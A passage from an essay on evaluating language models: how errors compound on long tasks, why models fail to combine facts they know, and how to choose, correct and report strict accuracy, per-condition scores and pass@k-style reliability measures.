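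Models' mistakes in ordinary addition also fit the idea that they lose track of positions. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that carrying errors and misaligned digits accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. One misalignment can make many digits wrong, so treating each wrong digit as an independent error would be misleading.

### Does the error rate rise with length?

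Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether errors are independent, using five models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. In one task, the models replaced each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. Each letter can be handled separately, so a mistake on one need not lead to a mistake on another. The other tasks were addition and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics.

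On all 19 combinations of model and task analysed, accuracy fell more sharply than a constant error rate predicts. Four other formulas fitted the data about equally well and mostly gave similar estimates of the length at which accuracy reached 50%, which ranged from 7 to 344 steps across the combinations. The shape of the curve therefore rules out a constant error rate but can't identify the mechanism. This also weakens the case for attention noise, because a good fit to an S-shaped curve is only weak evidence for any one explanation.

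Splitting the task also tests whether errors are independent. If every step had the same independent chance of failing, dividing a problem in half wouldn't help, because the model would still have to get every step right. But when Hou and colleagues split the quantum strings in two, the length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro got half the answers right rose from about 80 to 136, and with three pieces it rose to 155. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less under strict scoring because it often made mistakes when putting correct pieces back together.

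Hou and colleagues infer that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. There is a problem with using this to explain strict accuracy. Let hⱼ be the chance that a model makes its first mistake at step j, given that every earlier step was right. Then, with no assumption of independence:

strict accuracy(k) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₖ)

Under strict accuracy, an answer fails at its first uncorrected mistake, so any mistakes that follow from it lower only per-condition accuracy. Strict accuracy falls faster than exponentially with task length only if the chance of a first mistake at each step rises, either later in the answer or because the whole task is longer.

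Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. This avoids the difficulty of giving partial credit after an illegal move in a puzzle.

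All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even Qwen3-32B had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes it contained, the worse the models did on turn 100. With a correct history, very large models were still nearly perfect then, so most of their decline came from seeing their own errors.

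That decline would make the independence prediction too low, because an average over all turns includes the less accurate turns that follow a mistake, when the strict score is already zero. Accuracy on turns with a correct history is a better guide to strict accuracy. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes, possibly because they worked out each turn afresh.

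In other settings, accuracy may fall more slowly than independence predicts. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that in ordinary text only a few key tokens are hard, and that their number grows more slowly than the length of the text. This theoretical argument seems less relevant to a long sum, where every digit has to be right. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that models can sometimes recover from a mistake on long tasks, which also raises success above what independence predicts. It warns that most evidence of error rates rising after a mistake is observational, so some of the pattern may come from harder tasks.

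### Execution, search and practical limits

Raju and Netrapalli present their formula as an alternative to the claim that reasoning collapses. Their results support the view that errors accumulate on repetitive tasks, especially since several prompts contained the full algorithm. If a model has the algorithm and follows it correctly on shorter inputs, it probably fails on longer ones because it makes mistakes in execution. Sinha and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a task that gave models both the plan and the information they needed.

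But we can't infer much from this about tasks that require search. Raju and Netrapalli deliberately chose problems that a model can solve by repeating a simple procedure. They retested multiplication and the list problem from *Faith and Fate*, but not the logic puzzle, on which GPT-4's accuracy fell to 10% with four houses and four attributes. A model can copy every clue correctly and still fail the puzzle because it doesn't find the right chain of deductions.

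A gradual increase in errors can also make a model useless in practice. In the worked example, accuracy falls from 98% at length 50 to 1% at length 1,000, without a sudden drop at any particular length. *Sketchpad* (2026) reports a fall of this kind for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which solved all 20 of the 10-digit sums and none of the 20 with 1,000 digits.

The strongest models now start to fail at much greater lengths. In the same test, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol correctly answered all 120 multiplications, with numbers of up to 20 digits, and 19 of the 20 sums with 1,000 digits. If its errors were independent, its error rate on the sums would be about one digit in 20,000. But with only 20 sums, its true success rate at that length could be anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%.

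## Chains of known facts: when good scores on the parts hide a failure to combine them

A long sum has hundreds of steps where a small error can spoil the answer. A question that links a handof facts has only a few, so compounding errors should do little damage if the model knows the facts. Researchers call these multi-hop questions, and each fact the answer depends on is a hop. "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" has two hops, because the answer requires the director's name and the year of his birth.

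Suppose a model answers 98% of single-fact questions correctly. If its failures are independent, it will know all five facts in a five-hop chain about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). Even if they aren't independent, it will be missing a fact in at most 10% of chains. So if it gets only 50% of the five-hop questions right, then on at least 40% of them it knew every fact and still answered wrongly. Compounded errors on single facts alone would explain that score only if accuracy per fact were 87%.

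With chains of facts, the 98% average hides a serious failure to combine them. The usual worry is the reverse, as when critics objected that strict accuracy made a tiny error rate on Tower of Hanoi look like a collapse.

Real models show gaps this wide when they have to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, chained facts such as ages at death, atomic numbers and Nobel Prize winners. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right, and 96.8% of the chains when it could reason first. Opus 4 did better than Opus 4.5 when answering at once, but it got only 31% of two-hop questions and 7% of three-hop ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. For both models, the question was followed by a meaningless count from 1 to 300. Without the count, Gemini 3 Pro got only 46% and 18%, so part of the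 difficulty seems to be a lack of computation before the answer.

### Three ways to measure the gap

Ofir Press and colleagues named this problem the compositionality gap in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2023). They gave GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The gap is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose parts it answers correctly.

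The size of the gap depends on the denominator. If a model answers both parts correctly for 40 of 100 questions but gets the combined question wrong for 20 of those, the gap is 20% of all questions but 50% of the questions whose parts it got right. The second measure is better for comparing models, because the first also depends on how many individual facts each model gets right.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, used the narrower group of questions. On four kinds of two-step task, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, but it did not shrink between 70 and 405 billion parameters. Reasoning helped more than size at that point. GPT-4o had a gap of 49%, while OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini had a gap of 18%.

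Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, compared models with the independence prediction instead. They joined pairs of grade-school maths problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. With S₁ and S₂ for the accuracy on each set of problems alone:

reasoning gap = accuracy on the pairs − S₁ × S₂

Most models scored below zero. A small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-IT, solved over 80% of a set of competition problems but less than 60% of the pairs. Several models also did worse on the first problem when a second followed it, often because they overlooked a word such as "each".

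This formula can miss a failure to combine facts if a model's knowledge clusters. Suppose some films are famous and others obscure, so a model knows both facts for 60% of the two-hop questions and neither for the rest. If it answers 36% of all the two-hop questions correctly, the formula gives 0.36 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0, although the model fails 40% of the questions whose facts it knows.

### A gate for facts that the model reliably knows

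One correct answer doesn't prove that a model knows a fact, because it may have guessed or the wording may have happened to suit it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, therefore set a stricter test. Their 390 questions ask models to put historical events in order, find one that came after another, or find one that fell within an interval. The questions have a depth of 2 to 11, which is roughly the number of dates a model has to recall. (They are not chains in the strict sense, because a model can recall each date without knowing the others.)

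A question counts only if the model passes two checks, which together form the gate:

- It gives the right answer about every fact in each of four paraphrases.
- It answers every sub-question correctly on its own.

With G(d) for the number of questions of depth d that pass the gate and E(d) for the number of those that the model still gets wrong, the residual composition failure rate is:

R(d) = E(d) / G(d)

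Yu and colleagues compared four recipes for post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant:

- **None:** the base model, as it comes out of its initial training.
- **Human feedback:** training that rewards answers people prefer.
- **Distillation:** training to imitate another model's written reasoning.
- **Verified outcomes:** reinforcement learning that rewards answers a checker finds correct.

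The base models answered fewer than 15% of the fact probes reliably, so almost none of their questions passed the gate. Three post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 87.7% and 89.9%, but their failure rates on two-fact questions were 0% for Qwen3-8B (verified outcomes), 47% for DeepHermes 3 (distillation) and 12% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (human feedback).

A difference of 47 points between models with nearly equal knowledge is the paper's main result. It rests on no failures in 17 questions for Qwen3 and nine in 19 for DeepHermes. A split that uneven would come up by chance only about once in a thousand times, but so few questions can't show how big the difference is. The team's other question sets give very different sizes:

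| Question set | Qwen3-8B | DeepHermes 3 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two events, main benchmark | 0% of 17 | 47% of 19 | 12% of 25 |
| Short questions on shared facts | 0% of 360 | 16% of 360 | 11% of 360 |
| Harder short questions about time | 3% | 40% | 50% |
| Science and history mixed | 21% of 100 | 24% of 88 | 27% of 98 |

Qwen3 does best in every row, which supports the claim that recipes that give models similar knowledge can differ in how well the models combine it. But its lead over DeepHermes is 47 points in one row and 3 in another.

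### How much of the remaining failure is real

The gate reduces compounding without removing it, because some half-known facts pass. Suppose a model recalls half of all facts 98% of the time and the other half 70% of the time, and never makes a mistake in combining them. A half-known fact passes one check 70% of the time, but passes five checks (four paraphrases and a sub-question) only 17% of the time. This is the share of admitted questions that the model would still get wrong, if each recall is independent:

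| Facts per question | One check per fact | Five checks per fact |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 12% |
| 4 | 44% | 23% |
| 8 | 69% | 41% |

So imperfect recall alone could explain Qwen2.5's 12% failure rate on two-fact questions, but its rates of 70% at depth 4 and 81% at depth 8 are far above those in the table. Half-known facts also seem to matter less in real models than in this example, since leaving out the paraphrase check raised the measured failure rates by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points.

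Grading is a bigger problem. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the answers, and in a check of 225 of them it accepted only 56.5% of those a human considered correct. The sample favoured hard cases, so the usual rate is probably higher. Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 failures from the side experiments and attributed 28% to formatting or scoring.

Even some of the failures the paper presents as genuine look like mistakes in the test. Asked what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing, Qwen3 named Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight, which fits. The judge marked it wrong because the reference answer was the Cuban Missile Crisis. A sample question from the main benchmark asks which of four events fell between 1918 and 1969. It is supposed to have one right answer but has two, the discovery of penicillin and the Cuban Missile Crisis.

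The standard prompt also limited models to four sentences of reasoning. When Qwen3 could reason at length, its failure rate dropped from 57% to 29% at depth 4 and from 92% to 23% at depth 8. Much of the collapse was therefore a failure to combine facts in so few sentences.

The models behind the recipes differ in other ways besides post-training, so the team also trained one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in three ways on the same questions of depths 2 and 4. At depth 4, reinforcement learning cut the failure rate from 70% to 24.5%. Training on the correct answers cut it only to 64%, and training to imitate written reasoning raised it to 77%. Knowledge of the facts changed by only a few points.

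This is better evidence that the training method matters, but the model may have trained on the test questions, in which case it could have memorised some of the answers. The training set had 120 questions, exactly the number in the benchmark at those depths, and the sizes of the larger training sets match the benchmark in the same way. At depth 8, which this training left out, reinforcement learning only reduced the failure rate from 81% to 74%.

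### What a gate selects for

A gate selects a different set of questions for each model. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy questions about famous events and 50 hard ones about obscure events. Any model that knows the facts combines them correctly on 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones. A strong model knows all the facts, so its conditional score is 70%. A weak model knows the facts for 45 easy questions and 5 hard ones, so it scores 86%. The weak model looks better at combining facts because the gate removed most of its hard questions.

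Something like this probably happened in a benchmark of instructions for robots. Liu, Yang and Lei (2026), in *One Word, Different Action*, recorded real situations in which a robot could choose between several objects, and described them to language models in text. Each joint task combines two or three constraints, such as excluding one object, not inspecting another and choosing exactly two. For every joint task there are matching tasks that set each constraint separately. The score that links them is:

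conditional composition success = (joint tasks solved, with every matching single task solved) / (joint tasks with every matching single task solved)

| Model | Single tasks | Joint tasks | Conditional composition success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 99.4% | 94.9% | 81.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.8% | 83.6% | 61.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 87.8% | 82.8% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 64.5% | 100% |

Three of the four models fail some joint tasks after solving each part, which is the pattern the score is meant to detect. But Qwen2.5 has the lowest score on joint tasks and the highest conditional score. It solved every joint task that combined an exclusion with a number, but only 5% of those that combined an exclusion with a prohibition. If it also fails one of those constraints alone, the gate removes the joint tasks it fails, leaving the ones it solves. Liu and colleagues don't report how many tasks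 each conditional score covers, so a perfect score could be based on very few tasks.

The figures for GLM-5 are also inconsistent. A model should do better on joint tasks once the gate has removed those with a failed part, but GLM-5 does 13 points worse. If both scores counted the same kind of task, the gate could have admitted at most 28% of them, which is implausible for a model that solves 99.4% of single tasks. The conditional score may instead count groups of four related instructions and require all four to be right. If failures were independent, 94.9% per instruction would give 81% per group, close to the reported score. The conditional score would then be low partly because a single failure makes the whole group count as wrong.

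### Facts that a model knows only in isolation

A model can answer a question about a fact and still be unable to use that fact in a chain. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (*ImplicitHop*, 2026) tested this with facts from Wikidata, a public database. They removed chains that a model could answer by a shortcut and kept only those where the model answered correctly when asked about each fact separately. With reasoning turned off, versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron solved 37% to 64% of two-fact chains from memory, but at most 12% of chains with four or more facts.

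When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and mixed with decoys, all three models solved at least 94% of chains with up to three facts. So they could link facts they were given, but not facts they had to recall in the middle of a chain. They often failed on longer chains even when the prompt contained the facts. Kimi's accuracy fell from 99% with three facts to 29% with six. If its success rate per fact had stayed constant, it would have solved about 98% of the six-fact chains.

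Experiments on small networks suggest why recall fails in the middle of a chain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on single facts and on some two-fact combinations. The model learned to answer new combinations if the second fact had appeared as a second step in training, but stayed near chance if that fact had appeared only on its own.

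The lower layers worked out the intermediate answer correctly, but the upper layers then had to look up the second fact, which they had never learned to do. When the network trained on single facts, the lower layers did the lookup and the upper layers only passed on the result. Sending the information through the same layers twice largely solved the problem. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a similar failure. Accuracy was near-perfect on single facts about people, but at chance on two-hop questions about people whose facts had never appeared in combined contexts in pretraining.

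These are combination failures, but they also show that "known" means only that the model could answer in the format of the test. Wording also affects the answers. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 122 questions about facts it had passed the gate for, each in three prompt formats. It gave the same final answer in all three formats for only 24 questions, and in the plainest format it declined to answer 46% of the time.

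Repeated sampling can also make a model appear to know a part. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the example of a model that solves each of two subproblems half the time and gets two attempts. Tested separately, each subproblem has a 75% chance of being solved at least once, and the product of the two chances is 56%. But the model has only a 25% chance of solving both in the same attempt, so it succeeds within two attempts 44% of the time. This 12-point gap appears even though the model is no worse at the subproblems when it has to solve them together.

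In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a strong model split maths problems into steps. A tested model passed a step if at least one of its eight attempts was right, so it could pass a step that it usually gets wrong, as models could with hard constraints in ComplexIF. For all six models, the most common kind of failure was to pass every step but never get the final answer right. This happened on 33% to 48% of problems, or 24% to 37% without those that an AI reviewer flagged as grading errors.

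Lucky passes can't fully explain these failures, because the models also failed when the prompt contained the answers to all the steps. However, the gate didn't test the last step, which turns those answers into the solution, so some models may be unable to do that step. The problems were also unusual, because Wang and colleagues picked ones where a small model solved the steps but not the whole problem.

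They later rechecked 18 problems that they had labelled as genuine combination failures and found that five had faulty reference answers. When given every intermediate answer, Qwen3-8B, a different model from the one they had originally checked, solved 16 of the 18 at least once. On one problem, it solved each of the two steps separately in all eight attempts, but failed the full problem in all eight attempts even when given both answers. With the same help, the open model gpt-oss-20b solved that problem in six of eight attempts.

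## What the cases share, and how to choose and report the scores

Strict accuracy changed sharply in all seven cases, rising as models improved or falling as tasks got longer. In most of them, a more lenient score for the same models changed much less. The table compares the cases, and its last column compares strict accuracy with what compounding alone would produce from the models' performance on shorter or single-condition tasks.

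| Case | What varied | Strict accuracy | Gentler score | Worse than compounding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 arithmetic (Schaeffer and colleagues) | Model size | Near zero, then a jump | Wrong tokens per answer fell steadily | Yes for longer sums, which lowered accuracy per digit too |
| Exam questions (Du and colleagues) | Training loss | At the level of guessing, then a climb | The Brier score improved early, but only towards guessing | Not applicable, because each question has one condition |
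| Format constraints (Vasileva) | 1 to 12 constraints | 71% to about 1% | 71% to about 29% | Yes, 5.7% at eight constraints against about 15% |
| Conversations (Xu and colleagues) | 1 to 3 constraints | 33% to 13% | 33% to 38% | No, 12.5% against 5.0% |
| Tower of Hanoi (Shojaee and colleagues) | Number of disks | High, then zero | With 10 disks, the first wrong move came around move 100 | Not clearly, since one error in 150 moves explains most of it |
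| Long repetitive tasks (Hou and colleagues) | Number of steps | Sharp fall | Accuracy per turn also fell on running totals (Sinha and colleagues) | Yes, for all 19 combinations of model and task |
| Chains of facts (Yu and colleagues) | 2 to 11 facts | Steep fall with more facts | Models still knew the single facts | Yes, though grading errors and short answers explain part of it |

A fall to near zero looks much the same on a graph whether or not it is worse than compounding errors would produce, as with the format constraints and Tower of Hanoi.

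### Whether an answer is usable and what a model can do

Much of the disagreement over these cases comes from confusing whether someone can use the whole answer with what the model can do.

Strict accuracy measures whether a model's answers are usable, as long as its conditions cover everything the user needs. Someone who needs all 1,023 moves for the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi can't use a solution that breaks a rule at move 100. The collapse in accuracy is real for that person, whatever caused it, just as the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic accuracy was real for anyone who needed correct sums.

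Neither score establishes what a model can do. A model can have a strict accuracy of zero and still get 99% of the steps right. It can also have a fairly high per-condition accuracy without the ability being tested, like the imaginary model that never carries but gets 68.5% of the columns right.

Evaluators usually have to change the task to find out what a model can do. Testing each condition alone shows whether the model can meet it at all. Giving the model a correct position before every move, as Meyerson and colleagues did with Tower of Hanoi, removes the effect of earlier mistakes. Putting the facts in the prompt, as Detkov and colleagues did, separates linking facts from recalling them.

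### Deciding what counts as success

The choice of score should start with how the answer will be used. Suppose a travel agency wants a language model to fill in booking forms from customers' emails. The forms have one, four or eight fields, such as the traveller's name, the date and the passport number. Each field is a condition, and a program checks it against a value that two staff members agreed on.

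If the form goes straight to an airline that rejects it when any field is wrong, the agency should use strict accuracy. If a clerk corrects the form first, each correct field saves some typing, so per-condition accuracy is more informative. But it is a good measure of the work saved only if the clerk can see which fields are wrong. A clerk who has to check all eight fields against the email will save much less than seven eighths of the work when seven are right.

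Some tasks need a mixture of strict and per-condition scoring. A wrong passport number makes the booking useless, while a wrong seat preference is a nuisance. The agency could require every essential field to be right and give partial credit for the others. It should decide which fields are essential before it sees any results, so that it can't choose the division that favors its preferred model.

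Vasileva calls strict accuracy the metric that matters in deployment because all constraints must hold at once. That is true of a booking form, but an essay that meets eleven of twelve stylistic requests may be perfectly good. Strict accuracy also suits agents, which are models that act through software tools. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), agents carry out business tasks that change a database, and a program compares the final database with the expected one. An agent succeeds only if it makes every required change and no wrong ones. Partial credit would make little sense for an agent that refunds the right customer but also refunds someone else.

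### Checking the test before trusting the scores

Impossible tasks, output limits and format errors all lower strict accuracy, so the agency looks for them before it interprets anything. It starts with the eight-field form, which it has tested on 60 emails with ten attempts at each. This is how the score changes as the agency corrects the test:

| Eight-field forms | Fully correct | Total | Strict accuracy |
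|---|---|---|---|
| As first scored | 162 | 600 | 27% |
| Without ten emails that leave out a required detail | 162 | 500 | 32% |
| Counting 30 correct forms that the program couldn't read | 192 | 500 | 38% |
| After rerunning 40 answers that hit the length limit | 217 | 500 | 43% |

The three corrections add 16 points, and each needs its own justification.

**Impossible tasks.** The agency should identify impossible tasks without looking at the model's answers, for example by having staff fill in the forms. Dropping every email on which the model always failed would also remove hard emails that have a correct answer. Real customers will also forget details, so the agency should test separately whether the model asks for missing information.

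Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, also found several impossible tasks in IFEval, a published benchmark. One prompt told the model to repeat a sentence that contained commas and also to avoid commas. Another asked for the letter "o" at least six times, but the checking program required fewer than six. A third asked for at least four "#" characters, but the program could count only letters.

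If every model scores zero on a question, that is a good reason to check the question's wording. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) tested twelve models on school maths problems in eleven languages, and none solved the Bengali or Chinese versions of two problems. The English version of one problem gives each dog "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots. The expected answer was 89%, but the correct answer to the translated text was 11%.

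**Format errors.** The 30 unreadable forms are failures in use if the booking software can't read them either, but they are successes if the agency wants to know whether the model can extract the details. *One Success Isn't Reliability* counts format errors and even system errors as failed attempts, which suits a test of a whole system but makes the model look worse than it is. The agency can avoid the ambiguity by reporting the score both with and without the correction.

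An answer cut off by the length limit doesn't show what the model would have written next. The software may not mark such answers as incomplete, so searching for a marker can miss them. Beesetty found one that ended mid-sentence after 28,176 characters, with no marker.

Token limits can also make combined tasks look harder than they are. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, a model that answered two maths problems in one response had 10,240 tokens for both, while a model that answered them in separate stages had 10,240 for each. This comparison mixes the difficulty of combining tasks with the effect of having fewer tokens per problem.

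### Reporting both scores and calculating the prediction

After these checks, the agency has 50 emails for each form length, with ten attempts at each email. Half of the emails are clear and half are messy, with details scattered through long stories. For simplicity, suppose that all fields are equally hard and that emails of the same kind behave alike. These are the shares of fields that the model gets right:

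| | One-field form | Four-field form | Eight-field form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear emails | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Messy emails | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Average | 94% | 89% | 79% |

The next table adds strict accuracy and three versions of the independence prediction:

| Fields | Per-condition accuracy | Strict accuracy | Predicted from the overall average | Predicted for each email, then averaged | Predicted from one-field forms |
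|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 4 | 89% | 67% | 63% | 67% | 79% |
| 8 | 79% | 43% | 15% | 43% | 64% |

The observed score of 43% matches what independent failures would produce when clear and messy emails are treated separately. The prediction is 0.98⁸, or 85%, for a clear email and 0.60⁸, or 1.7%, for a messy one, and the average of the two is 43%. Raising the overall average of 79% to the eighth power gives only 15%, which is too low because it pools the two kinds of email. So there is no sign that failures cluster within individual forms, apart from the difference between emails.

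In general, if pᵢⱼ is the share of attempts at task i that meet condition j, and there are m tasks, then:

independence prediction = (1/m) × Σᵢ (pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × … × pᵢₖ)

An agency with several models would calculate this prediction separately for each model, then average the results. An easy check is whether the prediction equals the observed score at k = 1. Vasileva's published baseline fails this check.

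The formula needs repeated attempts at each task. With a single attempt, every pᵢⱼ is either 0 or 1, so the product is 1 when the answer meets every condition and 0 otherwise. The prediction then always equals strict accuracy. If the agency had only one attempt per task, it would have to group similar emails and estimate the pass rates for each group.

Even with ten attempts, the formula's prediction is biased slightly towards the observed score if failures cluster. For two fields, the prediction includes about a tenth of the covariance between them, because both pass rates come from the same ten forms. The agency can avoid this by assembling artificial forms that take each field from a different attempt at the same email. If failures are independent within emails, the artificial forms will be fully correct about as often as the real ones.

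### Testing for combination failure

The per-email prediction can't reveal combination failure because its pass rates come from the eight-field forms themselves, so the test uses the last column instead. If the model kept its one-field accuracy on the eight-field forms, it would get 0.98⁸, or 85%, of the forms right for clear emails and 0.90⁸, or 43%, for messy ones, averaging 64%. Compounding therefore explains the fall from 94% to 64%, and combination failure explains the rest, from 64% to 43%. All of the combination failure happens on messy emails, where accuracy per field drops from 90% to 60%.

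This comparison is only fair if the one-field forms use the same emails and cover the same fields as the long forms. Otherwise, a difference in what the two sets contain could produce or hide a drop, as may have happened in MathIF.

If the agency asks for each of a messy email's eight fields in a separate request, and the model keeps its one-field accuracy, the model should get about 43% of those forms fully right instead of 2%. Separate requests would make no difference for clear emails, where strict accuracy falls only because errors compound across fields. To improve results on clear emails, the agency would have to reduce the error rate per field, for example by checking each field.

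### What a score of zero can show

With the 25 answers per puzzle size that Shojaee and colleagues collected, a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate well above zero. If the true rate is q, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

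| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |

For larger tests, the upper limit is about 3 divided by n. (These are one-sided 95% limits. The more cautious two-sided version gives 13.7% for 25 attempts.)

The usual interval, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, doesn't work when every attempt fails. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the estimated standard error is then zero, but this doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. The interval would have no width even though the true rate is still uncertain.

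A strict accuracy of 11% can also correspond to high accuracy per condition. If errors are independent and equally likely on every condition, a model with a strict accuracy of 11.3% gets each condition right 76% of the time when there are eight conditions, 98% when there are 100, and 99.8% when there are 1,023. So 25 failures out of 25 on a ten-disk puzzle don't rule out a model that averages one mistake in 500 moves.

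In the booking example, a trial with 25 messy emails would have had about a 65% chance of producing no fully correct eight-field forms, even though the model gets 60% of the fields right.

### Repeated attempts are not extra tasks

The agency has 500 eight-field forms, but they come from only 50 emails. If it treats the forms as 500 separate pieces of evidence, the standard error of its 43% is 2.2 points. This is too small, because ten attempts at one email say little about other emails. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of an average over M tasks with N attempts each:

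variance = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task / N) / M

Here the success rate is about 85% for clear emails and 1.7% for messy ones. The variance between emails is 0.174 and the average variance within an email is 0.072, so the variance of the mean is (0.174 + 0.072/10)/50, or about 0.0036. The standard error is the square root of that, 6.0 points. If the 50 emails are a random sample of the agency's mail, the 95% interval runs from about 32% to 55%.

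More attempts at each email would barely reduce the standard error, which would still be 5.9 points with infinitely many attempts. With the same number of forms, one attempt at each of 500 different emails would reduce it to 2.2 points. But the agency couldn't then calculate the per-email prediction, so it has to decide what it wants to measure.

In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, treating every attempt as a separate task gave a standard error of 2.5 points instead of the correct 7.3.

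### One success, average success and success every time

With several attempts at each task, an evaluator can report three scores. The average is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The any-success score is the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds, and the all-success score is the chance that all K do. For a task with success rate p and independent attempts:

any success in K = 1 − (1 − p)^K

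success in all K = p^K

Papers usually call these pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. The capital K avoids confusion with the number of conditions.

The all-success score has the same mathematical form as strict accuracy, with attempts in the place of conditions, so pooling distorts it in the same way. The agency should calculate both scores for each email before averaging. With K = 3 and eight fields, the results are:

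| | For each email, then averaged | From the overall average of 43% |
|---|---|---|
| Any success in 3 | 52% | 82% |
| Success in all 3 | 31% | 8% |

Two retries would add only about nine points to the share of forms that go through, because the model already succeeds on most clear emails and nearly always fails on messy ones. An estimate based on the overall average would wrongly show the share nearly doubling.

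As with Vasileva's best-of-five test, the any-success score matters in practice only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. The airline can do this if it reliably rejects wrong forms. The all-success score is more relevant when nobody checks the answers and the same kind of request comes up every day.

#### Estimating the scores from a limited number of runs

Suppose a task has c successes in n runs, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, or zero if b is larger than a. The unbiased estimates are:

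any success in K ≈ 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

success in all K ≈ C(c, K) / C(n, K)

The simpler formula (c/n)^K overestimates the all-success score on average. With 10 successes in 20 runs and K = 5, it gives 3.1%, while the unbiased formula gives 1.6%. Milletarì and Kundu explain that the simple formula in effect draws the same run more than once, which isn't the same as making a new attempt. *One Success Isn't Reliability*, which has 507 tasks with 20 runs each, uses the unbiased formula for success in at least one attempt and the simple one for success in all attempts.

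*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* adds that these formulas assume exchangeable attempts, which requires that earlier attempts not affect later ones. If an agent changes a customer's record on the first try, the second try is a different task.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes the more basic mistake of counting one program's unit tests as separate attempts, when they are all conditions on the same answer. If a program passes four of its ten tests, the formula for the chance of at least one success in five attempts then gives 98%, although there was only one attempt and it failed. For a program that passes two of five tests, the same mistake gives 100%.

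#### What the spread between the scores shows

The gap between the any-success and all-success scores shows how much success depends on luck. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports all three scores for coding agents with K = 3, and the all-success scores are often only a third to a half of the any-success scores. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only the average, often from a single run, and rarely give the number of runs.

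The three scores can lead to different conclusions about whether a model has improved. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on business tasks. Average success rose in all five areas, by 4 to 15 points. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they succeeded at least once in five attempts, and with twenty attempts they were almost the same. This suggests that the training mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes. That is a real improvement for a user who gets one answer, but it gives little evidence of new abilities.

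### Tasks with several parts and several attempts

When a task has several parts, K attempts at the whole task are less likely to solve it than K attempts at each part. In an example from *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, a task has two parts, each with a 50% chance of success per attempt. With K = 2, the chance of solving the task is 43.75% if the model attempts the whole task each time and 56.25% if it attempts each part separately.

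The gap can become very large with more parts. With eight parts at 50% each and eight attempts, the chance that at least one attempt solves every part is about 3%, while the chance that every part is solved at least once is about 97%. An evaluator who reports only the share of parts the model has ever solved could therefore make a system that rarely solves the whole problem look nearly perfect. An engineer can still use the higher figure to estimate how much the system could gain by saving correct parts, if something could recognise them.

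Rankings can also depend on K, the number of attempts. The paper tested models on pairs of unrelated maths problems and required both answers to be right in the same attempt. With one attempt, Qwen3-4B solved 4.8% of the pairs and a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters solved 13.2%. With 128 attempts, they solved 38.0% and 37.2%. But the sampling settings also changed with K, so K may not explain the whole change.

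### Ten out of ten

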